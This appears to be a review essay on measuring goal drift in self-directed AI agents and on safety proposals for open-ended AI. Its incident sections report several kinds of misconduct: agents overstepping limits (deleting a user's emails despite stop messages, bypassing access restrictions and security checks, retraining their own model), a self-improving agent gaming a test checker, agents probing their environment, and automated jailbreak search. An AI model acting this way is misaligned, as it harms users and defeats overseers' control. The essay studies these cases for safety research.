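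Suppose researchers make ten copies of an agent after 100 goals and let each choose 500 more. The average total variation distance between pairs of copies is 0.4. When they repeat the test with copies made after 1,000 goals, the average is 0.1. The agent's direction was mostly settled by its thousandth goal, and a supervisor might have found it easier to change earlier. Some of the 0.1 would be sampling noise, which is about 0.03 for three kinds of goal and 500 choices.

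Forking would also make the steerability score more reliable. In the gardening example, the share rose from 10% to 25% after a request for 40%. Researchers could give the request to five copies and withhold it from the other five. If gardening rises to 20% in the copies without the request, the request added only 5 of the 20 points needed to reach 40%, so the score is 0.25 instead of 0.5.

Each copy needs the agent's memory, its current context, the state of its environment and any weights that have changed. Making such a copy is practical in a simulation. The software behind the Eko agents can already save and resume the agents and their world, although *Is this machine playing?* reports separate runs from the same starting point, not forks partway through. A robot in a real office can't be forked, because nobody can copy the office and the people in it.

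### When a change is not a fault

An agent's goals should change as it learns. Suppose an agent samples goals by learning progress and spends 60% of its practice on plants and 40% on animals. Once it has mastered plants, it should switch entirely to animals, so the total variation distance between its old and new goal distributions is 0.6. It makes more sense to measure drift by comparing the agent's choices with what its selection rule would produce from its current learning progress. That distance would be zero here, and a large one would suggest a fault. Agents like Voyager have no explicit selection rule, but researchers could compare their choices with those of forked copies.

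In *Auto Researching, not hyperparameter tuning* (2026), agents chose their own machine-learning experiments, and the variety of their choices fluctuated as part of normal operation. The entropy of those choices peaked at about 2.8, fell to 0.8 as the agents converged on one promising model, then rose to 3.8. Their prompts included diversity requirements that periodically pushed them to explore again. An alarm triggered by any large change in entropy would have gone off repeatedly. There is also no correct level of variety to aim for. *Entropy-Based Observability for AI Agent Behavior* (2026) notes that a wide range of strategies can be desirable in open-ended tasks but a problem if the outcomes become unstable.

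Choosing categories is also difficult, because researchers have to do it before they know what goals the agent will invent. The study of the Eko agents acknowledges that its fixed list of activities limits how much diversity it can detect. Merging categories can hide a change but can't exaggerate it, at least when the change is measured by total variation distance. If gardening stays at 30% while the agent moves from watering to spraying pesticide, a log that records only "gardening" will show no drift. An "other" category helps, because a rise in its share suggests that the list is out of date. When researchers add a category, they should also re-sort the old goals, or the new list will look like a change in the agent.

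Drift from an assigned goal is easier to interpret than drift among self-chosen goals. The trading agent was told which stocks to favour, so buying the others was an error, but an agent that shifts from goals about plants to goals about tools may have done nothing wrong. Evaluators therefore need to state their baseline, such as the agent's early distribution of goals, the broad aim in its prompt or the latest human request. If people ask for more gardening goals and the agent sets them, evaluators should measure later drift from the new distribution.

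The shares of a few specific kinds of goals may be more useful to a supervisor than the overall distance. A steady rise in goals that involve other people's files deserves attention even if the rest of the distribution is stable, while a large shift from drawing circles to drawing stars probably doesn't.

### Measures used on agents that choose their own goals

Researchers have already applied some of these measures to agents with at least some freedom to choose what to do:

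| Measure | Where researchers have used it |
|---|---|
| Number of distinct activities over time | *Is this machine playing?* |
| Entropy of choices | Molinaro and colleagues; *Auto Researching, not hyperparameter tuning* |
| How often the agent repeats its last goal | Molinaro and colleagues |
| Jensen-Shannon divergence between agents | *Auto Researching, not hyperparameter tuning* |
| Success rate for each kind of goal | Gaven and colleagues |
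| Change in an agent's written profile after messages from its user | Fan and colleagues |
| Share of relevant proposals with and without guidance | Ahn and colleagues |

Most of these measures describe variety or learning, and only the last two test the effect of human input. Even simple measures depend on good records. In *Auto Researching*, 78% of the experiments had no reliable label showing which agent chose them, because the logging changed partway through. Gaven and colleagues had an easier task because they built the goal space themselves and knew every category in advance.

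No published study appears to have measured how long vetoes last in an agent that sets its own goals, how quickly its goals respond to a request, or how far its forked copies diverge. The trading and coding experiments could be adapted for this. Researchers could let an agent choose its own goals for several hundred rounds, fork it, veto one common kind of goal in half of the copies, and count how often each group returns to that kind.

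## Observations of agents left running with little direction

Researchers have left agents alone for long periods and recorded what they did, without vetoing any of their goals. The fullest record is *Is this machine playing?*, in which a team at MIT put 13 agents, all named Eko, on a simulated island for 30 hours each. The agents had no task, which puts them at the free end of the ladder of goal autonomy.

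### Thirteen agents on an island

Each agent was an ordinary coding assistant, Claude Code running the model Claude Opus 4.7. It controlled a body that could walk, jump, and pick up, place and throw things. It perceived its surroundings only through text listing the position, size and colour of every object. The island had twelve cubes, a rock, a ring and raised platforms, the tallest of which was the Spire.

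Every hour, the software restarted the agent and reset the island. The agent kept only its own files, mainly a log of events and notes on what it had learned. Each session opened with the word "Begin". Whenever the agent stopped, the software sent it a message asking it to carry on doing whatever it wanted, and no person intervened.

The agents did have some direction. A file named SOUL.md described Eko as naturally curious, easily bored and fond of exploring. The researchers ran five more agents without the file and with a much shorter prompt. They saw no clear difference in the range of activities, which suggests that the description was not the main cause of that range, but five runs could be too few to detect a moderate effect. The control agents also kept the templates for their memory files, with instructions to separate verified facts from hypotheses and to note what would confirm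 or refute each hypothesis. Some of the agents' habit of running experiments may have come from those templates.

Changing the assistant made a much bigger difference. Five agents running GPT-5.5 and five running Kimi K2.6 had the same island and the same SOUL.md as the Claude agents, but did far fewer kinds of things. Only one GPT-5.5 agent recorded building a tower, and no Kimi agent recorded laying out a pattern on the ground. A language model that searched the records for playful episodes found about 38 per run for Claude, 22 for Kimi and 15 for GPT-5.5. Each model ran inside a different coding assistant, so the comparison can't separate the effect of the model from that of the software around it.

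### What the agents did with their time

Eight of the 13 Claude agents reached the top of the Spire, the earliest in hour 2 and the latest in hour 30. Four built a tower at least ten cubes high. Agent 9 spelled its name in cubes, set up a bowling game, used the ring as a basketball hoop and later laid out constellations. Agent 12 spent most of its run drawing with cubes. In each of 25 consecutive hours it made a figure, such as an anchor, a butterfly or a sailboat. Some agents also rested, answering the automatic messages with a single dot.

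All 13 agents started from the same state, so comparing them was in effect a forking test with the fork at hour zero. A supervisor who had watched agent 9 for 30 hours could have predicted little of what agent 12 would do.

The researchers compared this behaviour with four signs of play from research on people and animals. The agents made up unnecessary rules, returned to old activities in new forms, treated objects as if they were something else, and changed their goals readily. After agent 9 threw the ring into the sea, for example, it gave up on its throwing tests and built a heart as a memorial to the ring. The researchers don't claim that the agents enjoyed any of this, and they didn't identify what inside the model produces it. Claude models did much of the labelling, which may have favoured agents that describe their activities the way Claude does.

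An agent that sets its own challenges also has to judge whether it has met them. In hour 22, agent 10 wrote a program to juggle two cubes, recorded ten successful cycles, called the technique "bulletproof" and built a monument to the achievement. It then tried for 50 cycles. The program reported that all 50 had succeeded in 2.4 seconds, which seems too fast for real juggling.

A throw takes about 2.6 seconds to rise and fall, so the agent noticed at once that the result was impossible. Its program had been grabbing each cube again within about 80 milliseconds of letting go, and only the first cycle had been real. The agent cancelled the record and added a pause between cycles. With a 1.4-second pause it failed on the second cycle, but with a 2.4-second pause it completed ten real cycles in 30.7 seconds. It then corrected its notes.

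The juggling program was a faulty achievement test, and the agent found the fault without help. That is encouraging, but the agent had already accepted the ten-cycle result and became suspicious only when a longer attempt produced an absurd number. A subtler error might have stayed in its notes. The researchers chose this episode as an illustration, so it doesn't show how many false records the agents kept.

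### Gains on later tasks, and the effect of editing memory

After the 30 hours, the researchers gave each agent four tasks it had not been preparing for, with an hour for each. They compared the results with those of 13 new agents. Both groups used the same model weights, so any advantage had to come from the memory files.

| Task | Agents with 30 hours' experience | New agents |
|---|---|---|
| Build as many five-cube towers as possible | 8 of 13 built more than two, and the best built 16 | 2 of 13 built more than two, and the best built 6 |
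| Put as many objects as possible on the Spire | 10.3 on average | 3.5 on average |
| Throw a block onto the Spire without climbing | 3 of 13 failed | More than half failed |
| Build the tallest tower | About the same, but two agents managed only 4 blocks | About the same, and every agent beat 4 blocks |

To check that the notes were responsible, the researchers erased every mention of a chosen technique from an agent's files and retested the agent. The island starts with only enough cubes for two five-cube towers, but agent 2 had learned that throwing the rock hard enough creates new cubes. Without its notes on the rock, agent 2 built two towers on average instead of six, while its scores on the other three tasks didn't change.

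Some of the agents' notes were wrong. Agent 7 believed that it couldn't stack cubes reliably by placing them and that it had to throw them into position. When the researchers erased this belief, it built taller towers. Agent 12 had marked as "verified" that jumping was useless for climbing, and had advised itself not to waste time trying. It never got onto a raised platform during its 30 hours or in the later tests, although other agents routinely climbed by jumping.

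This false belief may also help explain why agent 12 spent so long drawing on the ground. If so, a supervisor could easily have mistaken a factual error for a preference. Asking the agent to climb more might have achieved little until somebody corrected the note.

The edits show that people can remove a skill or a mistake from this kind of agent by changing its text files. The evidence comes from three selected agents, with five test runs per task for each version, and covers only performance on assigned tasks. The researchers didn't test whether editing the notes changes what an agent chooses to do in its free time, which is what someone trying to steer its goals would most want to know.

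### A technique the designers didn't know about

Six of the 13 agents discovered that a block goes much higher if they throw it while jumping. The researchers had not known this was possible on their island. When Agent 1 threw a block from a standing position, it reached a height of 19.6, while one thrown on the way up in a jump reached 32.2. Agent 1 guessed that the block was picking up some of the agent's speed. It predicted that a block thrown on the way down would not go as high as one thrown from standing, and that block reached only 16.3.

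The guess was right. The island's code gives a thrown object 35% of the thrower's velocity. The researchers hadn't specified this rule, but an AI coding assistant included it when writing the code. The surprise was harmless here, and useful for getting blocks onto the Spire. But if the designers of a small world with only six commands didn't know everything an agent could do in it, the designers of a real workplace system are unlikely to know either.

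In early runs, agents also found things beyond the island. Some read the source code that defined the world, and some came across other runs and began interacting with them. Some worked out that they were in an experiment and started writing notes about what it was testing. The researchers then confined each agent to its own files and its own copy of the island.

They recommend playgrounds of this kind, with full recording, extra monitoring and containment, because self-direction can conflict with following instructions and so weaken oversight. They think an agent should be free to explore in a suitable setting but should strictly follow instructions elsewhere, such as when driving a car on the road.

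Each later task came at the start of a fresh session, so the tasks tested only part of that ability to switch. An agent in the middle of a game might respond differently. One new agent also mixed the two modes. It built two five-cube towers, decided that this was the maximum, and left to find something more interesting to do. While moving the rock, it noticed an extra cube, worked out where the cube had come from, and went back to build five towers. Leaving the task improved its result in this case, but the same habit could do damage outside a playground.

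### Agents with only a memory

Szeider (2025), in *What Do LLM Agents Do When Left Alone?*, gave agents only a memory and a way to message the person running the experiment. The prompt told them they had no task and could do what they wanted. Szeider ran each of six models three times, for ten cycles per run. The agent's final message in one cycle became its starting point for the next.

Szeider sorted the 18 runs into three patterns:

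- In seven runs, the agent gave itself a project. OpenAI's o3, for example, designed a search algorithm inspired by ants, wrote code for it and looked for bugs by reasoning, because it couldn't run the code.
- In four runs, the agent experimented on itself. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro predicted its own first action in the next cycle and got it wrong.
- In seven runs, the agent philosophised about its own nature.

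GPT-5 and o3 chose projects in all six runs between them, Claude Opus 4.1 chose philosophy in all three of its runs, and Grok 4 had one run of each kind. Szeider describes the consistent models as deterministic, which is too strong for so few runs. A model that chose projects 80% of the time would still choose them in all three runs about half the time. The models also all ran at a temperature of 0.2 or less, which tends to make repeated runs more alike.

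The set-up probably encouraged introspection too. The prompt described how the agent existed in cycles, and there was nothing outside its memory to explore. The person answering messages sometimes influenced the direction, for instance by challenging a connection Opus drew to a theorem in logic. On the island, a later version of Opus mostly built, climbed and threw things. Differences between the two versions may partly explain this, but an agent's surroundings seem likely to affect its choice of goals a good deal.

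No agent in Szeider's study asked for more abilities or tried to keep running after its session ended. This is only mildly reassuring, because the agents had no way to act outside the experiment and the sample was small. Some Eko agents did stray when they had the chance, and a behavior that occurs in 10% of runs has a 15% chance of being absent from all 18 runs.

### Two incidents with OpenClaw

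Agents in everyday use can reach real accounts and files. OpenClaw, an open-source agent, runs continuously on its user's computer. According to *Form Without Function* (2026), by default a scheduler prompts it every 30 minutes to work through a checklist of recurring tasks. This lets it act when nobody is watching, although a person usually chose the tasks.

In February 2026, an OpenClaw agent deleted emails belonging to Summer Yue, the director of alignment at Meta. Yue had set the agent's goal, asking it to look through her inbox and suggest what to archive or delete, but "don't action until I tell you to". The agent began deleting anyway and continued after she sent several messages telling it to stop. This account comes from Yue's own posts and screenshots, which the programmer Simon Willison reproduced.

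Later accounts vary. The OECD's *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent* (2026) reports that the agent deleted hundreds of emails and that Yue had to step in physically. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* records only that the agent reportedly tried to delete them.

According to Yue, her inbox was so large that it triggered compaction, in which an agent summarises its earlier context to make room for more, and the summary left out her instruction to wait. This is plausible, and it would be a case of commitment drift. But it can't be the whole explanation, because Yue sent her stop messages after the deletions had begun. The agent may not have received them until it finished what it was doing, or it may have read them and continued, and each fault would need a different fix. Yue was unsure of the full cause. In a follow-up that appears in Windows Central's *Meta's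 safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*, she said she had already deleted all the "be proactive" instructions she could find, but might have missed one.

The other incident, in the same month, involved an agent that went by the name MJ Rathbun. It submitted a change to matplotlib, a widely used program for drawing charts, and Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer, rejected it. The agent then published a post attacking Shambaugh personally. The first-hand source is Shambaugh's account, which Willison (2026) drew attention to at the time.

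The agent's operator later came forward anonymously and described the project as a social experiment to see whether an agent could contribute to open-source scientific software. A person had therefore set the broad aim, but if the operator's account is accurate, the agent chose the attack itself.

The operator couldn't tell which version of the model had introduced or changed some of the lines in SOUL.md, the agent's behaviour file, and had switched between models from several companies. They only assumed that the changes began after they connected the agent to Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. People often retell this with more certainty, as the story of an agent that rewrote its own SOUL.md. daily.dev's *An AI Agent Blackmailed a Developer. Now What?*, for example, states as fact that the agent made the file more aggressive, adding lines such as "Don't stand down".

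The agent may well have edited the file, but nobody has shown that it did so without prompting or that the edits led to the attack. A dated history of the file, with the author of each change, could have settled whether the agent was prompted. The operator left the agent running for six days after it published the post, so the lack of supervision is better established than the self-modification.

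### Drift on Moltbook

Moltbook gives researchers far more agents to observe. For *MoltNet*, Feng, Huang and colleagues (2026) collected the activity of about 148,000 agents during the site's first month, including more than a million posts. They asked whether agents stuck to the interests in their written profiles.

An agent takes part in Moltbook after a user installs a file that adds the site to the agent's checklist. Every 30 minutes, the agent fetches further instructions from the site and follows them. A person or the site therefore sets the goal of taking part, and the agent decides what to post, though people sometimes influence that too. Feng and colleagues cite research by Li that traced many of the site's viral events to humans.

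Feng and colleagues measured how similar each agent's posts and comments were to its profile, using a score that is higher for texts with closer meanings. Among agents active for at least a week, the average fell from 0.509 on the first day to 0.476 by the seventh. They interpret this as a weakening of the agents' declared interests. Yet when they paired profiles with activity from randomly chosen agents, the median score was 0.491. Even on the first day, what the agents wrote had hardly any connection with their profiles, so that connection could not weaken much.

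The study's other main result is that, for 71% of 9,214 agents, posts were less similar to the profile after the agent's most popular post than before it. The average similarity score fell from 0.345 to 0.256. Upvotes might have caused this, but similarity was falling over time anyway. A fairer test would split each agent's history at a randomly chosen post and check whether similarity fell less than it did after the most popular post.

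A fad could also have lowered the scores. On 9 February, 96% of all new posts were standardised messages for trading a token on the site. If an agent joined in after its most popular post, the upvotes would seem to have made it abandon its interests, even if they had no effect.

*Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (2026) studied the same site but found that changes in what individual agents wrote were generally modest, went in no common direction and were smaller in the most active agents. The two results are compatible, because an agent can ignore its profile and still write consistently. Neither study measured the goals behind the posts.

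### OpenAI's long-running model

The most informative account from a developer is OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026). It describes an internal model that OpenAI built to work for very long periods and had earlier used to disprove a well-known conjecture in geometry. People set the model's tasks, but during limited use inside the company it sometimes overstepped its limits to complete them.

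In one case, the model was working on a public benchmark and had instructions to share its results only within the company. The benchmark's instructions asked for public submissions. The model followed those instead, spent about an hour finding a way past the restrictions on outside access, and published its result. Earlier models had given up when they reached the restrictions. The conflicting instructions may explain why the model tried to publish, but not why it bypassed the restrictions.

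In another case, the model worked around a security check that blocked its access to other systems' private solutions. It openly and accurately described what it was doing, both to the user and in its reasoning, but OpenAI's controls mostly judged one action at a time, and each step could look acceptable by itself.

OpenAI paused access to the model and built new tests from the failures. It also found that its models were worse at retaining instructions during long runs, much like the problem Yue described. It trained the model to retain them better and added a monitor that reviews each whole session and can pause it until the user has looked at it. When OpenAI replayed a small set of the earlier cases, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged all those they missed to be low severity. It then restored limited access and reported no serious circumvention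 over the next several weeks.

These are good reasons to believe that the failures happened and that the safeguards helped. How much they helped is harder to judge, because OpenAI assessed its own work and gave no counts. The replays were also imperfect, since the model didn't always attempt the same thing twice.

### Cause, frequency and stakes

Testing what causes incidents like these requires an experiment. In September 2026, the security company Irregular published *Agentic Self-Modification in Open-Weights Systems*, a controlled study of agents that alter themselves. The researchers asked a coding agent to fix an application that was giving wrong answers. The application and the agent ran on copies of the same language model. Without being told to, the agent retrained the model and installed the new version, which would also power future copies of the agent.

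Here too, people had set the goal and the agent had chosen the means. By varying the conditions, Irregular found that agents were more likely to propose retraining when they had access to training tools and the model's weights, and less likely when there was an obvious fix in the application's own code. The MJ Rathbun case can't support comparable findings because it involved one agent with one history, and its operator didn't keep track of the changes.

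Two reports show that agents can fail in serious ways, but not how often they do so in ordinary use. Shapira's *Agents of Chaos* describes two weeks in which twenty researchers tested agents that had email accounts and persistent memory, some of them by trying to make the agents fail. The eleven case studies include agents that obeyed people other than their owners and agents that took destructive actions. Because the researchers were looking for failures and then selected examples, the number of cases can't be used to estimate a rate. Hsiao (2026), in *Lab self-investigations show AI agents improvising past their own guardrails*, summarises later incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic that also occurred outside ordinary use, in internal tests with reduced or absent safeguards. To estimate a rate, a developer would have to publish the number of sessions as well as the number of incidents.

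Long quiet periods can make an agent seem safer than it is. If an agent did something seriously harmful once every 10,000 hours on average, someone who watched it for 390 hours, the total length of the main Eko experiment, would have a 96% chance of seeing no such harm. A thousand copies running day and night would together cause it about once every ten hours.

The stakes also differ between settings. The island reset every hour and contained nothing of value, so an Eko agent never had to choose between pursuing an interesting activity and respecting someone else's property. An agent that recognises an experiment, as some of the early Eko agents did, may behave differently in it. A change of scale can also be enough to cause a failure. Yue's agent had worked well on a small test inbox before it failed on a larger one.

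## What the safety proposals recommend and what supports them

OpenAI added its session monitor after the model had overstepped its limits. Three papers on open-ended AI try to recommend safeguards in advance. In 2020, Ecoffet and colleagues wrote that they had few confident recommendations, and mostly proposed experiments. In 2024, Hughes and colleagues set out minimum requirements: people should be able to understand what an open-ended system produces and to direct the system, and it should alert them to surprising results. In 2026, Sheth and colleagues went further and listed many safeguards, which they describe as research directions, not complete solutions.

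### Understanding and directing the agent

The most ambitious experiment that Ecoffet and colleagues propose would train a second system, a controller, to set an open-ended system's incentives. In the goal-setting loop, the controller would change how the agent chooses goals. If developers wanted an agent that could look after a greenhouse, for example, the controller would try different weights on novelty and learning progress over many simulated runs, and learn which ones tend to produce such an agent. Developers would have to state exactly what they want, which is itself a hard problem, but the experiment would show whether anyone could steer the system even if the goal were stated perfectly.

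Ecoffet and colleagues also want automatic interpretability, meaning tools that explain how a network works without months of manual analysis, because an open-ended search might invent new kinds of network faster than people could study them. Hughes and colleagues suggest designing systems to teach their observers. For example, an agent could attach a note to each new goal, listing the skills it will use and the changes it expects to make. People would still have to check these notes against the agent's behaviour.

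The definition of open-endedness that Hughes and colleagues use suggests a way to find surprising results. A model could predict the agent's next goal, and people would read the ten least expected goals out of every thousand. The list would often include nonsense, and a harmful goal that the agent set every night would soon become predictable and drop off. The system would therefore need a separate estimate of harm.

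Sheth and colleagues recommend layered oversight, in which monitors that use little compute screen everything and pass doubtful cases to a stronger model or a person. They also suggest overseers that keep learning alongside the agent, because a fixed monitor may not recognise new kinds of goals. But an agent and overseer that learn together might develop meanings that people don't share, as speakers and listeners that trained together did in the picture games. Developers could look for this by comparing the overseer's decisions with those of an older, frozen copy.

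Continual alignment is a proposal to update the feedback an agent learns from as its abilities grow. For example, if a gardening agent learned to order supplies online, people would rate some of its proposed purchases and retrain it on those ratings. This works only if the agent still responds to correction. *Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One* (2026) argues that an agent able to change how it learns could keep performing well while later corrections became ineffective.

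Ecoffet and colleagues make two further proposals for use after a search has produced results. The first is to let people select which results to build on, with a model of their preferences making most of the selections. Earlier trials showed that human selection can make a search more efficient, but not that it makes the results safer. The second is to train agents in a rough simulator and test them in a more accurate one that stands in for the real world. Ecoffet and colleagues suggest trying this with POET, a system that evolves obstacle courses along with agents to cross them. Researchers could change some of the physical constants and see which agents still get across.

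### A complexity budget

Sheth and colleagues propose limiting how complex an agent's products can become, or how much they can change from one to the next, so that people can keep up with them. Suppose the greenhouse agent may add only one condition at a time to a goal a reviewer has approved. After "keep the seedlings moist", it could propose "keep the seedlings moist and the room below 25°C", but not a plan with 12 conditions for rebuilding the watering system.

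It could still reach that plan in 11 steps, because a limit on each step only slows the growth in complexity. The reviewer's work would also grow, because the twelfth condition might conflict with any of the 11 before it.

Wang, Dorchen and Jin (2025), in *On the Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents*, give a mathematical reason to limit the total as well. In their example, a learner sorts points on a line into two classes, using the sign of a polynomial:

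w₀ + w₁x + w₂x² + … + w_d xᵈ.

The learner raises the polynomial's degree d by one whenever this improves its own measure of usefulness. With 20 training points, a polynomial of degree 19 can fit any labels, even random ones, so a perfect fit is no evidence that the rule will work on new points. A limit on step size would have allowed every step, because each raised the degree by only one.

Wang and colleagues proved that a self-modifying learner keeps a general guarantee that it can learn only if the capacity of the full set of rules it could reach has a fixed limit. Capacity is roughly the number of points a set of rules can fit, however those points are labeled. Their "Two-Gate" test accepts a change only if it improves results on separate validation data by a set margin and keeps capacity below a cap that depends on the amount of training data.

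This is good support for a total cap on what a learner can become. However, the guarantee has to hold for every possible distribution of data, so a learner that exceeded the cap might still do well in practice. The theorem also doesn't show that people would understand the goals of an agent that stayed below the cap. A budget for goals would need a measure of how hard they are to review, and length is a poor one, since a goal as drastic as "Delete everything" is very short.

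### Selective discovery

A search usually identifies bad results by trying them. Ecoffet and colleagues ask whether a search could instead find good results without ever trying dangerous ones, an ability they call selective discovery. Their simplest test is to discover as many new behaviors as possible without ever running one that crashes into a wall.

A harder version uses MAP-Elites, an algorithm that divides possible results into a grid and keeps the best one it finds for each cell. The search would receive a list of cells to fill and a list of cells in which it must never find a good solution. For instance, it might have to invent good rakes and shovels without inventing a good weapon, by carefully selecting which tools to modify.

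Sheth and colleagues suggest that an agent explore only within a small distance, ε, of behaviour already known to be safe. Suppose a robot starts 2 metres from a wall and may set itself goals up to 10 cm beyond the farthest point it has safely reached. After 19 successes it is 10 cm from the wall, and its next goal takes it into the wall. If it could detect the wall from 30 cm away, it would have time to stop. The method therefore needs a way to detect danger from more than one step away. Sheth and colleagues also want the measure of novelty to include how close the agent is to breaking a safety constraint, and they cite reinforcement learning techniques that could reject unsafe behaviour during exploration.

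Distance is much harder to define for written goals. "Wipe the counter" and "wipe the hard drive" are close in wording but not in their effects. Sheth and colleagues suggest that language models could judge the risk instead, but AutoRT's filter shows how much risk they can miss.

"Never" is also a hard standard to meet for an agent that keeps running. If each attempt has a one in 1,000 chance of a crash, the chance of at least one crash in 1,000 attempts is 63%.

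### Open-ended search as a safety tool

Open-ended search can also help find failures. *Rainbow Teaming* (Samvelyan, Raparthy and colleagues, 2024) used MAP-Elites to look for prompts that make language models give unsafe answers. Its grid had 100 cells, one for each combination of ten risks, such as criminal planning, and ten styles of attack, such as role play. At each step, one language model rewrote an earlier prompt to suit a chosen cell, and the target model answered the new prompt. A judge model then compared this answer with the answer to the prompt already in the cell, and the search kept the prompt that produced the more unsafe answer.

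After 2,000 steps, about 92% of the stored prompts worked against Llama 2 and Llama 3 models, and 98% worked against two others. A search that didn't build on its earlier prompts did worse.

Samvelyan and colleagues then ran the search 15 times against a Llama 2 model and trained the model to refuse the prompts from 12 of the runs. The success rate of prompts from the other three runs fell from 92% to 0.3%, and the model's scores on tests of mathematics and general knowledge changed little. But when they ran a new search against the retrained model, 39% of the resulting prompts succeeded.

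Someone who tested the model only with the old attacks would have thought the problem was almost solved. This is strong evidence for repeated evaluation, which Sheth and colleagues recommend. The search keeps the best attack it can find for each cell, so the 39% doesn't measure how often ordinary harmful requests succeed. Samvelyan and colleagues expected more rounds of searching and retraining to help further. A later method, *RainbowPlus* (2025), outperformed earlier ones in a comparison with nine alternatives.

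The judge can be wrong in this kind of search too. In a separate cybersecurity test, the automatic judges counted every prompt as a success, while human experts judged between 80% and 94% of them successful.

Sheth and colleagues accept that open-ended search is useful for safety, but say the same methods can produce failures that are harder to predict. They want testers to attack the whole open-ended process instead of a fixed model. This would take far more work than *Rainbow Teaming*, where each of the 2,000 steps needed only one new answer from the target model. If each step required watching an agent set 500 goals, a search of the same length would involve a million goals.

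### What the builders of a self-improving agent did

In *Darwin Gödel Machine*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) built a coding agent that rewrites its own code. At each step, the system picks an earlier version of the agent, which reads the logs of its own test results, proposes an improvement and makes it. The new version then takes a coding test and joins an archive if it can still edit code. Over 80 steps, the best score on SWE-bench, a set of real programming problems, rose from 20% to 50%. The agent wrote its own subgoals for an objective that people had set.

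The builders ran everything in a sandbox, with time limits and limited network access. The agent could change its own Python code but not the language model behind it. The archive recorded the ancestry of every version, so the builders could trace a change or go back to an earlier version. This safeguard also improved performance, since a system that kept only its latest version did worse.

The system could test a change and add it to the archive without a person's approval. A run took about two weeks and produced fewer than six new versions a day, so a person could probably have reviewed them all. The agent couldn't edit the process that chose which versions to build on. Zhang and colleagues kept that process fixed to save computing power, not for safety, and they suggest letting future agents change it.

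A smaller experiment shows what these safeguards could miss. The language model sometimes made up a tool's result without using the tool, and Zhang and colleagues asked the system to fix this. The agent's code added markers to the log whenever the agent used a tool, and a checker counted a tool use as fake if the markers also appeared in the model's own text. One version of the agent removed the markers, despite instructions not to change them, and got a perfect score of 2.0 without solving the problem. A version that made real progress scored 1.67.

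The sandbox could not have prevented this, because the agent never left it. Zhang and colleagues had already hidden the checking code from the agent, which they found made this kind of cheating less common but didn't stop it. They were able to find the edit responsible by using the archive. Moving the logging to a part of the system that the agent can't change would have blocked this particular trick, and they suggest exploring an unmodifiable part that could evaluate and halt the rest.

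*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) later added the missing approval step. It recommends testing each new skill in isolation, then having a person approve it before it enters the permanent library. This would suit an agent like Voyager, which stores its skills as separate programs. It would be harder to apply to Live-SWE-Agent, which *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes as changing its own tools while it works.

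*Self-Evolving Agent Harness* (2026) adds that creating a capability shouldn't give an agent the authority to use it. An agent that writes a program for sending email would still need permission to send any. The paper also points out that going back to an earlier version undoes only some effects, since it can restore a deleted program but can't unsend an email.

### Which recommendations have been tried

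| Recommendation | How it would work | Trials so far |
|---|---|---|
| Learned controller | Adjusts incentives to reach a stated objective | None known on an agent that sets its own goals |
| Automatic interpretability | Explains new networks without manual analysis | Manual studies of robot policies such as π0.5 |
| Human selection at scale | People, or a model of their preferences, choose what to build on | Pictures and robots, to improve the search |
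| Selective discovery | Rules out dangerous attempts in advance | Related methods in reinforcement learning |
| Transfer tests | A second simulator stands in for the real world | None known in this form |
| Flagging surprises | Sends unexpected results to people | None known for self-chosen goals |
| Layered oversight | Cheap checks first, then a person | AutoRT's robots |
| Co-evolving oversight | The overseer keeps learning alongside the agent | None known |
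| Complexity budget | Caps total complexity or the size of each change | Proofs about learners, not goals |
| Written rules | A model compares each goal with the rules | AutoRT's robots |
| Continual alignment | Updates feedback as abilities grow | Related methods on bounded tasks |
| Repeated evaluation | Searches for failures again after each change | Llama 2, before and after one round of retraining |

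AutoRT provides the most direct evidence because its robots proposed their own tasks, but it still relied on people to catch what its filter missed.

### Could agents regulate themselves?

Some more optimistic researchers argue that groups of open-ended agents may learn to cooperate without imposed rules. Sheth and colleagues reply that coordination isn't evidence of safety, and that a group can amplify a failure. The token-trading fad on Moltbook supports their reply, because the agents acted alike but that didn't show they were acting well. Cooperation would be reassuring only if it also benefited people outside the group and continued when agents could gain more by cheating.

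### Whether constraints would destroy the benefit

Others doubt that any constraint can work without removing what makes open-ended AI useful. Sheth and colleagues reply that they don't want to restrict development broadly, and that finding risks early could prevent excessive regulation later. Their reply gives a reason to study constraints but doesn't show that constraints work.

Scrivens (2026), in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Safety Verification for Self-Improving Systems*, turns the doubt into mathematics. A gate examines each change that a system proposes to its own weights, and accepts or rejects it. If safe and unsafe changes look partly alike, a gate that rejects nearly all the unsafe ones must also reject many safe ones. When the gate's measurements follow two bell curves of equal width, the largest share of safe changes it can accept is

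Φ(Φ⁻¹(δ) + Δ).

δ is the share of unsafe changes it lets through, and Δ is the distance between the centres of the two curves, measured in standard deviations. Φ gives the share of a standard bell curve below a given point, and Φ⁻¹ gives the point below which a given share lies.

| Unsafe changes accepted per million | Separation (Δ) | Safe changes accepted per million |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 87 |
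| 1,000 | 1 | about 18,000 |
| 1 | 4 | about 226,000 |

The first row is bleak, and Scrivens cites measurements of three systems with separation below 0.1, where a gate would do little better than chance. The last row shows how much a gate's performance depends on the information available to it. A reviewer may learn little about the effects of a change to weights by inspecting it, but learns a lot from reading a written goal such as "delete the backups". The theorem covers changes to weights, so it doesn't directly limit how well people can filter written goals.

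A gate can avoid the limit by accepting only changes it can prove safe. Scrivens's version works like the ε-neighbourhood, but calculates how far the system can move from a known safe point before it could become unsafe. In a test on GPT-2, a small language model, it accepted 35.2% of safe changes and no unsafe ones, if its estimates of the network's sensitivity were correct. The method needs a mathematical definition of safety, and nobody has mathematically defined what makes a goal one that people would approve of.

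*Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates* (2026) proposes a statistical gate that accepts a change to an agent only with enough evidence that the change improves it. Each decision uses up part of a fixed allowance for errors. For example, if the total allowance is 5% and each decision uses half of what is left, the first gets 2.5% and the tenth about 0.005%. The evidence required therefore keeps rising, and the paper accepts that the gate may eventually stop approving changes.

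The trade-off would be less severe if mistakes did less harm. In the table, a gate allowed to pass 1,000 unsafe changes per million accepts about 200 times as many safe changes as a gate allowed to pass only one. The looser limit might be reasonable in a sandbox where developers can undo the damage, but not for an agent that can send emails or move money.
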